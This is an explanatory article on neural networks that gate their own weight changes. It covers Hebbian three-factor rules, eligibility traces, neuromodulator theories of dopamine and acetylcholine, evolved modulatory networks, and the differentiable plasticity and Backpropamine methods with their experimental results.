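# Neural networks that learn to gate their own weight changes

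## What does it mean for a network to gate its own weight changes?

An artificial neural network turns inputs into outputs by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the first unit drives the second. In nearly every network in use today, a training procedure finds the weights once and they stay fixed afterwards. In a small family of networks, some of the weights keep changing while the network runs, and the network computes a signal, called the gate, that controls when the changes happen, how large they are and, in some designs, their direction. The changes are called plasticity, a word from neuroscience for the way a connection strengthens or weakens because of its own activity. Brains regulate their plasticity with neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and acetylcholine that act on many neurons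 at once and alter how they respond or learn.

Related ideas date back to the start of the field. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, point out that McCulloch and Pitts discussed changing synapses, the junctions between neurons, in their 1943 paper on idealised neurons, and proposed replacing them with loops of activity that could imitate the effect. Fixed weights drew more criticism in the early 1980s. In 1987 Hinton and Plaut gave each connection a slow weight and a fast one, though the same training algorithm adjusted both, at different speeds. In the early 1990s Schmidhuber introduced networks that learned how their own connections should change.

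### Why a language model's weights stand still

A running network contains two kinds of numbers, activities and weights. Each unit computes its activity by multiplying the activity of each unit before it by the weight on the connection, adding up the results, and passing the sum through a simple function. Activities change with each new input. The weights do not depend on the input, and they store what the network has learned.

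During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with a target, works out how to change each weight slightly to reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this many millions of times. The standard method for working out the changes is backpropagation. Running the finished network is called inference. An ordinary language model uses the same frozen weights for every user, and even a long conversation doesn't change them.

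Yet such a model can adapt during use with fixed weights. If a user mentions a dog's name in the first line of a conversation, the model can recall it in the fiftieth. The transformer, the standard design for language models, does this through its activity. For each piece of text it reads, it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, and it uses the store to produce the next word. The store grows with the conversation up to a fixed limit, and the model loses whatever falls outside it. *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, from an online textbook of the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, describes how the same mechanism lets a model learn a new task from its prompt without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. The chapter also recounts a 2018 experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained a network on gambling tasks where the odds of the two options varied.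 After enough training, the network adapted to new odds with its weights fixed, because its activity recorded which option had been paying out.

There is a practical reason to leave a network's weights alone. A network that learns a second task by ordinary training tends to lose what it learned from the first, a failure called catastrophic forgetting. In *Improving the adaptive and continuous learning capabilities of artificial neural networks*, Mei, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2025) attribute this to new learning overwriting unprotected memories, rather than to a shortage of storage. Healthy people rarely show anything comparable, though learning a new sport can disturb the movements of a similar one. A network that keeps learning while in use therefore needs some way to determine which experiences can change which weights.

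### The Hebbian rule and its third factor

The simplest rule for changing a weight without an outside teacher goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection grows stronger when the neuron on one side helps to fire the neuron on the other. In its plainest mathematical form:

change in weight = learning rate × presynaptic activity × postsynaptic activity

The presynaptic neuron is the sender and the postsynaptic neuron is the receiver. If either is silent, the product of their activities is zero and the weight doesn't change. The rule needs only information available at the synapse, so it is plausible for brains and takes little computation on machines.

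It also has two serious faults. The first is that a larger weight produces a larger output, which increases the weight further. If a unit has a single input held at 1, its output equals its weight, and with a learning rate of 0.1 each repetition multiplies the weight by 1.1. After fifty repetitions the weight is more than a hundred times its original size. Designers therefore add a ceiling or a slow decay. The second fault is harder to fix. The rule strengthens the connection between neurons that fire together whether or not the result is useful, so a wrong move that fires two neurons strengthens their connection as much as a right one.

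A three-factor rule deals with the second fault by putting a gate where the constant learning rate stood:

change in weight = gate × presynaptic activity × postsynaptic activity

If the two neurons' activities are 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.4, and a gate of 0.1 raises the weight by 0.04. A gate of zero leaves the weight unchanged, however active the neurons are, and a gate of −0.1 lowers it by 0.04. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, stress that the third factor, here the gate, controls the direction of learning as well as its speed. Some biological evidence supports both roles. *Hebbian Learning with Global Direction* (2026), which builds a training method on the idea, cites experiments in which dopamine determined whether Hebbian change occurred, and others in which stimulation by noradrenaline or acetylcholine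 altered its direction.

In the basic version, the gate is a single number that reaches every synapse, and the other two factors determine which synapses it can change. Neurons that release dopamine or acetylcholine branch over large regions of the brain, so thousands of synapses receive the signal at once, but it can change only those whose two neurons were recently active together.

Gerstner and colleagues also describe versions in which each neuron gets its own third factor. Backpropagation is the extreme case, where the third factor is an error computed separately for every neuron. Since ordinary training also fits the equation, the equation alone does not identify networks that gate their own learning. A network gates its own learning when the third factor is one of its outputs, computed during use from its own inputs and state. Those inputs may include a reward, but no outside trainer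 works out the weight changes.

### A trace that waits for the gate

Rewards usually come after the neural activity that led to them has ended. Neurons fire for a few thousandths of a second, while reaching for a cup takes about a second. Multiplying the reward by whatever activity is present when the drink arrives would strengthen the wrong connections.

Theorists answered this with the eligibility trace, a fading record at each synapse of recent joint activity. The rule then has two steps:

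change in trace = learning rate × presynaptic activity × postsynaptic activity − trace / decay time

change in weight = gate × trace

Both lines describe change per unit of time. Joint firing raises the trace but does not change the weight. If the gate opens while some trace remains, the weight changes in proportion to what is left. With a decay time of one second, 37 per cent of the trace remains after one second and less than 2 per cent after four.

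For simple actions, theory called for a trace that lasts roughly 0.2 to 2 seconds. Gerstner and colleagues explain why with the example of a baby who grabs at a milk bottle three times and succeeds on the third try. If the trace fades in much less than a second, nothing remains of the successful grab when the milk comes. If it lasts many seconds, the two failures get almost as much credit as the success. For years, there were hardly any measurements to test the predicted range.

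In *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity* (2014), Yagishita and colleagues studied neurons of the striatum, a deep brain region that helps to select actions and receives a heavy supply of dopamine. They used light to release glutamate, the usual excitatory transmitter, at individual synapses, made the receiving neuron fire just afterwards, and repeated this pairing ten times in about a second. They also used light to trigger a burst of dopamine at various moments before, during or after the pairings. After fifteen rounds, they measured the volume of the spine, a small bump on the receiving neuron, as an indicator of the synapse's strength.

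Spines grew only when dopamine came 0.3 to 2 seconds after the start of the glutamate input. Gerstner and colleagues count from the end of the one-second pairing. Measured that way, growth was greatest when dopamine began 0.4 seconds before the end and still visible when it began one second after. Dopamine two seconds early or four seconds late had no effect. The larger spines also passed larger currents, which showed that the synapses had strengthened. The timing depends partly on protein kinase A, an enzyme that dopamine activates. It became active in the thin outer branches of the neuron only within the window, because other enzymes there quickly break down the messenger that switches it on. "About a second" is a fair summary of the window, although *Signaling models for dopamine-dependent temporal contiguity in striatal synaptic plasticity* (Urakubo, Yagishita and colleagues, 2020) puts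 it more loosely at a few seconds.

The time window differs at other synapses. Gerstner and colleagues review work by He and colleagues on slices of cortex, where firing the sending neuron before the receiving one left a trace that noradrenaline could turn into strengthening up to five seconds later, but not ten. Firing them in the opposite order left a shorter trace, which serotonin could turn into weakening after 2.5 seconds but not after five. In the hippocampus, a region essential to memory, Brzosko and colleagues used a pairing that by itself weakens synapses. Dopamine during the pairing or a minute afterwards turned the weakening into strengthening, but dopamine half an hour later did not. The tags that mark a synapse for long-term storage last about an hour. The brain therefore has several chemicals that act on different traces in different places, rather than a universal one-second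 gate, and the same chemical can permit a change in one region and reverse it in another.

### Fast weights, slow weights and two loops of learning

A machine version of this needs two sets of weights. Irie and Gershman use "fast weights" for the set that changes while the network processes its input, and "slow weights" for the set that is learned in training and normally stays fixed afterwards. In the simplest design, the slow weights compute two lists of numbers from each input. The network multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other and adds the resulting grid to its fast weights. This is essentially a Hebbian update, with the two lists in place of presynaptic and postsynaptic activity.

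Learning happens on two levels. In the inner loop, the fast weights change within one episode, such as one maze, one game or one document, according to the network's own rule. The outer loop is ordinary training, which adjusts the slow weights over many episodes so that the inner loop learns well. Because the slow weights also compute the gate, the outer loop trains the gate too. If opening the gate when a reward is surprising leads to better episodes, training will tend to push the slow weights that way, without anyone having to specify that rule.

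Irie and Gershman suggest that the inner loop corresponds to what neuroscientists call learning, while the outer loop is closer to evolution, which shaped the molecular machinery that makes learning possible. The comparison is apt, except that an animal keeps what it learns for life and a gated network may not. In *Backpropamine*, Miconi, Rawal and colleagues (2020) trained gated networks by gradient descent and started the changing part of each connection at zero in every episode, so the networks forgot what they had learned in the previous one. Only changes that carry over between episodes raise the question of value stability, which is whether a model's priorities and limits stay the same as it goes on learning.

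### What dopamine and acetylcholine tell the synapse

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) gives the classic account of what triggers dopamine release, based on recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. A light came on, the monkey touched a lever, and a drop of fruit juice followed. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst after the juice. After several days, they fired after the light instead and no longer responded to the juice, which was now expected. If the juice failed to come, their firing fell below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due.

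Dopamine firing therefore did not track reward as such. It tracked how far events turned out better or worse than the animal's predictions, a quantity that learning theorists call the reward prediction error. Schultz and colleagues matched it to a formula from machine learning:

error = reward now + discount factor × value predicted for the next moment − value predicted for this moment

The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The prediction is a sum of weights, one for each cue, and each weight changes by the learning rate times the cue times the error. When a cue already predicts the food perfectly, the error is zero, so the weight of a second cue added alongside it doesn't change. Rats show the same effect. Once they have learned that a light reliably predicts food, they don't learn to associate food with a sound that accompanies the light.

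Dopamine activity matches prediction error well, but not perfectly. Dopamine neurons also fire at novel stimuli, at least for the first few presentations. *Dopamine, Inference, and Uncertainty* (Gershman, 2017) describes several other departures from the pure error account and explains them by letting the animal's beliefs about what causes what shape the error. It is therefore safer to say that dopamine carries something like a prediction error.

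Acetylcholine looks more like the learning rate in the same formula. A learning rate sets how far each new experience moves the weights. A higher rate speeds up learning but also speeds up forgetting. For example, a running estimate that moves 0.01 of the way towards each new observation averages over roughly the last hundred observations. If it moves 0.5 of the way instead, it follows the latest observations closely, and one from ten steps back contributes about one part in two thousand. The best rate depends on the situation, since an animal fighting for its life has more to gain from fast learning than one that is resting.

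The biological evidence fits this reading reasonably well. Loss of acetylcholine suppresses the changes that experience normally produces in the cortex, and extra acetylcholine paired with a sound or a touch makes the cortex reorganise. Drugs that block one class of acetylcholine receptor make it harder for people to form new memories, but they can still recall old ones.

In 2002 Doya combined these pieces into a single scheme that assigns each of four neuromodulators, the chemicals involved, one quantity from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2024) describes the scheme as one of the earliest such mappings and arguably the most influential.

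| Neuromodulator | Quantity in Doya's scheme | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Reward prediction error | Strengthens what led to a better outcome than predicted; a negative value weakens it |
| Acetylcholine | Learning rate | New experience counts for more, and old experience fades faster |
| Noradrenaline | Inverse temperature | The system picks its best-rated action more often and explores less |
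| Serotonin | Discount factor | Distant rewards count for more |

Only the first two rows concern weight changes directly. The other two affect how the system chooses and what it tries to maximise.

In Doya's scheme, dopamine signals reward prediction error and acetylcholine controls the learning rate, so the common claim that dopamine controls the learning rate is imprecise. A learning rate is a multiplier that cannot sensibly be negative, whereas dopamine can rise above or fall below its resting level. A system that only learns to predict the next sound or word also has a learning rate, but it has no reward prediction error. More dopamine often means more learning because a larger error produces a larger weight change, even if the learning rate stays the same. Both quantities multiply the weight change, so both are gates in the broad sense. An acetylcholine-like gate can speed learning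 up or shut it off, but reversing it requires a signal that can be negative, like dopamine's. An artificial network with a single gate signal has to combine the learning rate and the signed error in one number.

### Learning rate or uncertainty?

In *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention*, Yu and Dayan (2005) give acetylcholine a different role from the one Doya gave it three years earlier. They propose that acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty and noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty. Expected uncertainty is familiar unreliability, as when someone who checks the weather forecast every morning knows that it is sometimes wrong. Unexpected uncertainty arises if the forecasts suddenly become much worse, say because El Niño has set in, and the old relationship may no longer hold.

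Their evidence for acetylcholine comes largely from an attention task in which an arrow hints where a target will appear. People and animals respond faster when the hint is right than when it is wrong, and the gap shows how much they rely on it. Nicotine, which mimics acetylcholine, narrowed the gap, and scopolamine, which blocks acetylcholine, widened it, as expected if acetylcholine signals that the cue is unreliable. For noradrenaline, they cite a maze experiment in which the useful cues changed without warning from spatial to visual. Rats with boosted noradrenaline caught on to the change sooner.

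The two signals also compete in the model. After a wrong hint the learner has to judge whether this was an ordinary miss or a sign that the rules have changed, and Yu and Dayan derive the point at which it should conclude that they have:

noradrenaline > acetylcholine / (0.5 + acetylcholine)

If the cue normally fails 1 per cent of the time, the threshold is about 0.02, and a single miss can be reason enough to abandon the cue. If it fails 30 per cent of the time, the threshold rises to about 0.38, and a single miss is little reason to abandon it.

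The accounts of acetylcholine as a signal of uncertainty and as a learning rate are related but not equivalent. Someone who is unsure should learn faster, so a signal of uncertainty could set the learning rate, and Yu and Dayan do say that acetylcholine promotes learning about the current situation. *Uncertainty in action-value estimation affects both action choice and learning rate* reports that uncertainty changed the learning rate of rats, and it lists both readings of acetylcholine without choosing between them. But in Yu and Dayan's model, how much a single trial changes the estimated reliability of the cue depends on the number of trials since the rules last changed, which the model stores separately from acetylcholine. High acetylcholine also makes the learner slower to decide that the rules have changed, whereas a higher learning rate should make every new outcome count for more.

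Experiments have not settled whether acetylcholine signals uncertainty. *Acetylcholine in amygdala does not encode outcome uncertainty* (Dahan, 2022) did not find the signal in that region and calls direct evidence for the uncertainty account scarce. A review, *The Many Roles of Precision in Action*, cites a drug study of dopamine, acetylcholine and noradrenaline that on the whole supported the link between acetylcholine and uncertain cues, but adds that studies of all three together remain rare. Timing may explain part of the confusion. *Vigilance, arousal, and acetylcholine* distinguishes slow signals that affect learning from fast ones that affect how an animal interprets what it is currently sensing, and one chemical could carry both. A single parameter can also depend on more than one chemical. OIST's chapter mentions a 2021 model in which serotonin, which Doya's table pairs with the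 discount factor, helps to adjust the learning rate. Mei and colleagues conclude that several neuromodulators typically share one task.

A network designer doesn't have to settle the dispute. They can give the network a gate, feed the gate any signals that might be relevant (reward, surprise, the network's recent errors), and let the outer loop find out which ones it should respond to. Doya's table and Yu and Dayan's model then serve as hypotheses about what the gate might learn to respond to.

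### Activity, weight or weight change

In the literature on artificial networks, "neuromodulation" refers to at least three operations, and papers do not always distinguish them. Suppose a connection has a weight of 0.5 and an input of 1, and a modulating signal of 2 arrives for a single moment.

If the signal scales activity, the receiving unit's output doubles from 0.5 to 1. When the signal ends, the output returns to 0.5 and the connection is unchanged. The gates in a long short-term memory network, an older design for processing sequences, also scale activity rather than weight changes. They control how much stored activity the network keeps and how much new activity it lets in, while every weight stays fixed.

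The signal may instead scale the weight the network uses. The stored weight remains 0.5, but for that moment the network behaves as though it were 1. A single connection gives the same output as in the previous case. The two cases differ only in larger networks, where scaling a weight can strengthen one of a unit's inputs without changing the others. Irie and Gershman note that a popular form of hypernetwork, a network whose output sets the weights of another, produces such scaling factors for whole rows or columns of weights. Once the factor returns to 1, the scaling has no lasting effect on the weights.

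A signal that scales the weight change, by contrast, affects later outputs but not the current one. With a Hebbian rule, a basic learning rate of 0.1, a gate of 2, an input of 1 and an output of 0.5, the weight change is 2 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.5, or 0.1. The output at that moment is still 0.5, but the weight is now 0.6, and it stays there after the signal has gone, until further learning, decay or a reset changes it. The network therefore responds differently the next time it receives the same input.

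Real neuromodulators mix these operations. Yu and Dayan cite experiments in which acetylcholine and noradrenaline weakened signals between cells within the cortex but not signals arriving from the senses, which changes processing immediately. They also cite experiments in which the same chemicals helped lasting changes form. The effects interact too, because raising a neuron's activity increases the Hebbian product, and therefore the weight change, even when the gate is constant. To find out which operation an artificial network relies on, an experimenter can switch off the modulating signal, clear the stored activity and present the old input again. The network will still give a new answer only if its weights have changed.

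## How can gradient descent teach a network when to learn?

Some training method has to set the slow weights that compute a gate, and the effect of opening the gate may not show until many steps later. Researchers at first used simulated evolution, which scores whole networks, copies the best ones and changes the copies at random. Gradient descent, the method behind most modern training, is more direct because it calculates which way to change each trained number to reduce the error. To use it on a gate, a designer needs an unbroken chain of calculation from the gate's value at one moment to later errors.

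### Gates that evolved

In *Evolutionary advantages of neuromodulated plasticity in dynamic, reward-based scenarios*, Soltoggio, Bullinaria and colleagues (2008) evolved networks to steer a simulated agent through a T-shaped maze. On each of 100 trips, the agent had to go down a corridor, turn left or right, collect a reward and return home. One end of the maze held a reward of 1.0 and the other 0.2. The large reward moved about every 50 trips, so the agent had to abandon what it had learned and search again. A harder version of the task had two turns in a row, four ends and 200 trips.

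The networks contained two kinds of neuron. Standard neurons passed on activity in the usual way. Modulatory neurons had no effect on the activity of the neurons they reached. They controlled how far the weights on those neurons' incoming connections changed:

weight change = tanh(modulatory input / 2) × plasticity term

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1 and preserves its sign, so a modulatory input of zero freezes the weights and a negative one reverses the change. The plasticity term had four parts: one proportional to the product of the two neurons' activities, one to the sender's activity alone, one to the receiver's alone, and a constant. Evolution set the size of each. Mutations could also add, copy or delete neurons, so evolution determined whether a network had a gate, what triggered it and which neurons it reached.

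Soltoggio and colleagues ran evolution 50 times under each of three conditions: fixed weights, weights that were always plastic, and plastic weights plus modulatory neurons. In the single maze, the plastic networks did far better than the fixed ones. Adding modulatory neurons helped only a little there but a great deal in the double maze, where the networks that had them came close to the best possible average score of 195.2. One network that solved the double maze had just two modulatory neurons and one standard neuron besides its output. Its plasticity term had lost the Hebbian part and depended only on the receiving neuron's activity.

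To test whether the modulatory neurons were useful, Soltoggio and colleagues continued evolution for another thousand generations in which mutations could delete neurons but not add them. The modulatory neurons disappeared when modulation had no effect on plasticity, but about two per network survived when it did. The team also switched off modulation in successful gated networks. The agents still walked straight along corridors, turned at junctions and crashed no more often than before. But most could turn in only one direction, and none could learn where the large reward was.

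So the networks could move around the maze without the gate, but they needed it to learn about the reward. With modulation switched off, they generally did worse than networks that had evolved without modulation, which suggests that the gated networks had evolved a different kind of solution that depended on the gate.

Evolution works by trial and error, and Soltoggio, Stanley and Risi (2017) point out in *Born to Learn* that it must discover both which signals should trigger modulation and which neurons should receive it. This was feasible for networks with a few hundred connections. In a network with millions, testing a random change to one connection reveals very little about how to improve the rest.

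### Making plasticity trainable

Miconi (2016), in *Learning to learn with backpropagation of Hebbian plasticity*, worked out how to apply gradient descent to connections that change during use. The method splits each connection into a fixed part and a changing part:

effective weight = w + α × Hebb

Here w is an ordinary weight, Hebb is a running record of the two neurons' joint activity, and α is the plasticity coefficient, which sets how strongly that record affects the connection. If α is zero, the connection is fixed, and if w is zero, it is entirely plastic. If α is negative, joint activity weakens the connection. The papers call Hebb a "Hebbian trace", but it differs from the eligibility trace of the previous section because it affects the connection's strength immediately, without needing a gate.

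In the simplest version, the record is a running average:

new Hebb = (1 − η) × old Hebb + η × presynaptic activity × postsynaptic activity

The number η (eta) is the learning rate of the inner loop. Hebb starts at zero in every episode and changes at every step. The outer loop adjusts w and α only between episodes, so they stay constant during each episode. The 2016 experiments used a preset constant for η, but later versions train it along with the other parameters.

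The difficulty is working out how α affects the error. A slightly larger α directly changes the neuron's current output by an amount proportional to Hebb times the current input. It also changes the current output indirectly, because a different α would have changed the neuron's earlier outputs, which went into the Hebb values of all its incoming connections. Miconi derived a formula that adds up both effects by working back through the episode. Standard software can now do the same calculation automatically.

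In one of the 2016 tasks, a small network received two patterns of eight numbers, each once with its label, and then had to give the right label whenever either pattern appeared. Halfway through the episode the labels swapped, and the network received each new pairing once. All the networks that trained on this task ended up with negative plasticity coefficients on the connections from the patterns, and when Miconi allowed only positive coefficients, training failed.

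The runaway growth of the plain Hebbian rule explains this. With a positive coefficient, the old association grows so strong before the labels swap that a single example cannot erase it. With a negative coefficient, each repetition shrinks the association, leaving enough to give the right answer but little enough for one new example to overturn. Training had tuned how quickly the network lost an association, but it could not speed up that loss at the moment of the swap, because α is the same at every step. Miconi noted that brains also control when to apply plasticity, and proposed a trainable version of that control as the next step.

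*Differentiable plasticity* (Miconi, Clune and Stanley, 2018) showed that the method worked in networks with millions of trained numbers. The main test was of memory. In each episode the network saw five new random patterns of 1,000 bits, three times each. It then received one of them with half the bits blanked out and had to restore the missing bits. The network was recurrent, meaning its neurons feed back into one another, so activity at one step influences the next. It had 1,001 neurons and about two million trained numbers. After around 200 training episodes, it got fewer than 1 per cent of the bits wrong.

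The team could not get a long short-term memory network (LSTM) to do this task. Even after they cut it to two patterns of 50 bits, an LSTM with 2,050 neurons took about 500,000 episodes to learn it imperfectly. A plastic network with 51 neurons took 2,000 episodes. But the task suits plastic networks unusually well. Hopfield had shown in 1982 that a hand-designed network with Hebbian connections could store and complete patterns like these. The experiment is good evidence that gradient descent can find such a solution on its own, but weaker evidence about how much plasticity would help on other tasks.

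### Putting the learning rate under the network's control

In 2019, Miconi and colleagues presented *Backpropamine*, which added the missing control over when a network's weights change. They describe it as the first method to train networks with gated plasticity by gradient descent. It has two versions.

In the simple version the network gets one extra output, M(t), where t is the time step. This is the gate, and it takes the place of the constant learning rate:

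new Hebb = clip(old Hebb + M(t) × presynaptic activity × postsynaptic activity)

The clip operation keeps Hebb between −1 and 1, which stops runaway growth. α therefore sets the largest contribution that the changing part can make to the weight. The formula has no decay term, so the connection's stored value does not change when M(t) is zero.

At each step, the network uses its current effective weights to compute its activity, and from that activity it computes its answer and M(t). It then multiplies M(t) by the product of activities at each plastic connection, adds the result to that connection's Hebb value, and uses the new weights at the next step. In a recurrent layer of 200 neurons, the same M(t) scales the updates to 40,000 connections.

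The simple gate can act only on activity that is present when it opens, so the network has to keep some activity going until a delayed reward arrives. The retroactive version adds an eligibility trace, E, modelled on the experiments in which dopamine acted on synapses that had been active about a second earlier:

new E = (1 − η) × old E + η × presynaptic activity × postsynaptic activity

new Hebb = clip(old Hebb + M(t) × old E)

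The number η now sets how quickly the trace builds up and fades.

For example, a connection might have w = 0.2, α = 0.5 and η = 0.1, with E and Hebb both starting at zero. The sending neuron has an activity of 1 and the receiving neuron an activity of 0.8, so the trace E becomes 0.1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The gate is closed, so the effective weight is still 0.2. In the next step both neurons are silent, and the trace fades to 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.072.

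Now the gate opens with M = 0.9. Hebb becomes 0.9 × 0.072 = 0.0648, and the effective weight becomes 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.0648 = 0.2324. If M were −0.9, Hebb would be −0.0648 and the effective weight would be 0.1676. The same past activity can therefore strengthen or weaken the connection, depending on a signal that arrives after the activity has stopped. If the gate had opened after ten quiet steps instead of one, the trace would have decayed to 0.028 and the weight would have risen by only about 0.013.

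The simple version would have left the weight at 0.2 in this example, because the product of activities was zero when the gate opened. If the same gate of 0.9 had opened while both neurons were active, Hebb would have risen to 0.72 and the effective weight to 0.56. A simple gate can make a much larger change in one step, but only if it opens while both neurons are active.

### How the error reaches the gate

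The errors or rewards of the episode are the only training signal for whether the gate M(t) should have been higher or lower at each step, because M(t) has no target value of its own.

In the example, the effective weight depends on M through the product of α and the trace, which is 0.5 × 0.072 = 0.036. Raising M by 0.1 would therefore have raised the later weight by 0.0036. Suppose the network uses this connection again three steps later and makes an error. Backpropagation finds that the error would fall by 2 for every unit of extra weight. It follows that the error would have fallen by 2 × 0.036 = 0.072 for every unit of extra M, as far as this one connection is concerned. The full calculation adds up the same quantity for all the plastic connections:

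effect of M(t) on error = sum over connections of (effect of the changed weight on later error × α × trace)

In the simple version, the product of the current activities replaces the trace. If the sum shows that a higher M would have reduced the error, training adjusts the slow weights that compute M so that similar activity produces a higher M in future. If a lower M would have reduced the error, training adjusts these weights the other way, and M can become negative.

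The procedure, called backpropagation through time, treats the whole episode as one long calculation and goes through it in reverse. It also counts indirect effects, because a changed weight alters later activity, which alters later traces and gate values. Every step in the calculation is a multiplication, an addition or a smooth function, except the clip, which blocks the error signal at any connection where it has cut Hebb off at the limit.

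Under this formula, training gets stuck only if every α is zero and the gate is always zero. When every α is zero, no error reaches the gate, and when the gate is always zero, Hebb stays at zero and no error reaches α. A non-zero value of either one lets the error reach the other. Small random starting values for the α coefficients, as in the sample code in *Differentiable plasticity*, are enough to keep training from getting stuck.

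Tasks with rewards have no correct answer from which to compute an error, so *Backpropamine* uses advantage actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method, in the outer loop. An extra output of the network predicts the reward still to come. Training makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than predicted, and less likely if it led to less. The resulting error signal passes back through the weight changes to M(t) in the same way.

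### A gate with no fixed meaning

The equations of the inner loop don't tie M(t) to a reward prediction error, although the name "Backpropamine" suggests that M(t) behaves like dopamine, and so like such an error. Only the outer loop uses a prediction error, as just described. The network outputs the gate and its prediction of future reward separately, and it receives the reward as one more input. Miconi and colleagues suggest that the gate could use any signal the network can compute, including surprise.

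The slow weights that compute M(t) from the network's activity stay fixed during an episode, although that activity has passed through plastic connections. *AutoHebb* (Levine, van Dijk and Kay, 2026), a later design, computes the gate in a separate control network.

Miconi and colleagues plotted the gate in eight trained networks, four of each version, and the patterns differed widely. One retroactive network tended to produce a negative gate after a reward and a positive gate after a penalty, while one simple network did the opposite. In two of the retroactive networks, the gate swung strongly positive after the reward signal and then strongly negative. All eight networks performed the task well.

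Part of this variety is superficial. Reversing the signs of both M(t) and every α leaves every effective weight unchanged, because the two reversals cancel. A negative gate after a reward can therefore strengthen the same connections that a dopamine-like gate would. One can't tell from the gate alone, without the plasticity coefficients, whether the network is reinforcing or suppressing what it has just done. The differences in timing are harder to dismiss, since changing signs can't turn a single pulse into a rise followed by a fall.

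Miconi and Kay (2025) give a clearer example in *Neural mechanisms of relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly*, where they used the retroactive equations in a network of 200 neurons. The network had to learn the order of a list of items from pairs, and a signal after each choice showed whether the choice was right. In the network they analysed, the gate was negative when this signal arrived, whether the choice was right or wrong. One step later, it was strongly negative after wrong choices and positive or close to zero after right ones.

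Miconi and Kay traced the two pulses to different jobs. The earlier one linked items that had appeared together, and the later one corrected their estimated places in the list. A pure reward prediction error would have distinguished right from wrong choices at the earlier step too. Training also set η close to 1, so the eligibility trace held almost nothing from before the most recent step. The network bridged the delay by reactivating altered versions of the items, although the equations allowed a longer trace.

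A gate that is free to take any form can strengthen the wrong connections. Suppose M(t) simply copied the reward, and the network received +1 on 80 per cent of trials and −1 on the rest. The average gate would be 0.6. The connection between any two neurons that were active together on every trial would then grow, even if their activity had nothing to do with the reward. A reward prediction error avoids this, because it averages zero once the predictions are accurate. *Backpropamine* lists this interference between plain Hebbian growth and reward learning among the problems still to be addressed. A designer can build in a prediction error to prevent it, or leave training to find a remedy.

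### Cues, a maze and a newspaper corpus

The first of the three experiments in *Backpropamine* resembles a test for laboratory animals. In each episode, the network received four new cues, each a random string of 20 bits. One was the target, but the network wasn't told which. On each trial it saw two cues, one after the other, then had to respond 1 if the target was among them and 0 if it wasn't. A correct response earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one a penalty of 1. An episode lasted 200 steps, enough for about 15 trials. The pauses varied in length so that the network couldn't rely on a fixed rhythm.

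The network had 200 recurrent neurons, and only the connections among them were plastic. Miconi and colleagues trained each type of network ten times. Both gated versions learned the task. Networks with ungated plasticity and recurrent networks with fixed weights failed, although all of them received the reward as an input.

In a control experiment, Miconi and colleagues used the same four cues in every episode, each just four bits long. Networks with ungated plasticity also learned this task, only somewhat more slowly than gated ones, so a gate is not essential for learning which cue brings a reward. The team hypothesises that the gate helps when a network must memorise unfamiliar, complicated cues and find out which of them is the target at the same time, but says that more work is needed to establish which problems benefit from a gate.

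In the second experiment, the network moved through a maze of 9 × 9 squares with a reward at an invisible location. It could see only the squares immediately around it. Whenever it reached the reward, it jumped to a random place and had to find its way back. The reward stayed in the same place for the 200 steps of an episode and moved in the next. Over nine runs of each type, networks of 100 neurons with a gate collected more reward than those with ungated plasticity, which could already do the task to some extent. The simple gate's lead was statistically significant at some points during training.

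The third experiment tested the model on English text from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection with 929,000 training words and a vocabulary of 10,000. The model reads the text one word at a time and predicts the next word. It is scored by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words that would make the next word as uncertain as it is under the model's predictions, so a lower score is better.

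Miconi and colleagues added plasticity to one of the four sets of recurrent connections inside an LSTM. Each layer had its own gate, and trained weights scaled the gate's signal separately for each plastic connection. They shrank the plastic models slightly so that all the small models had the same number of trained parameters, about 4.8 million, and tuned the training settings separately for each type of model.

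| Model | Perplexity on test text |
|---|---|
| Small LSTM, fixed weights | 104.26 ± 0.22 |
| Small LSTM, ungated plasticity | 103.80 ± 0.25 |
| Small LSTM, simple gate | 102.65 ± 0.30 |
| Small LSTM, retroactive gate | 102.48 ± 0.28 |
| Large LSTM, fixed weights | 62.48 (62.40 to 62.60) |
| Large LSTM, simple gate | 61.44 (61.37 to 61.68) |

The figures for the small models are averages over 16 runs with 95 per cent confidence intervals, and those for the large models are medians over five runs with the full range. In the small models, plasticity alone lowered perplexity by 0.46 and the simple gate lowered it by a further 1.15, both statistically significant reductions. The eligibility trace lowered it by another 0.17, which fell just short of significance (p = 0.066), so the experiment gives little reason to prefer the retroactive version for language.

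The large model had about 24.2 million parameters and was close to the best of its time. Its gain of 1.04 is consistent across runs, since the two ranges do not overlap. But there was no large model with ungated plasticity for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the gate and how much from plasticity itself.

Transformers have since replaced LSTMs of this kind in language modelling, and Irie and Gershman call the transformer today's de facto standard for processing sequences. Part of its appeal is that it can process every word of a training text in parallel. A fully recurrent network has to process the words in order, and so does a network like *Backpropamine*'s, because its weights at each step depend on the gate at the step before.

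### Why language gained so little

The network learned the cue task only with the gate. On language, the retroactive gate and plasticity together reduced perplexity by 1.7 per cent. The typical probability that the small model assigned to the correct next word rose from about 0.96 per cent to 0.98 per cent. This improvement is repeatable but too small to notice in use.

The most likely reason is that the cue task relies more on the changing weights than the language task does. In the cue task, the cues and the target are new in every episode, so the slow weights cannot store them. English grammar and vocabulary are much the same from one text to the next, so ordinary training can put them in the slow weights. An LSTM also keeps track of recent words in its activity. This leaves the plastic connections to store only what is peculiar to the current text and too much for the activity to hold,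 such as an unusual name or a writer's habits.

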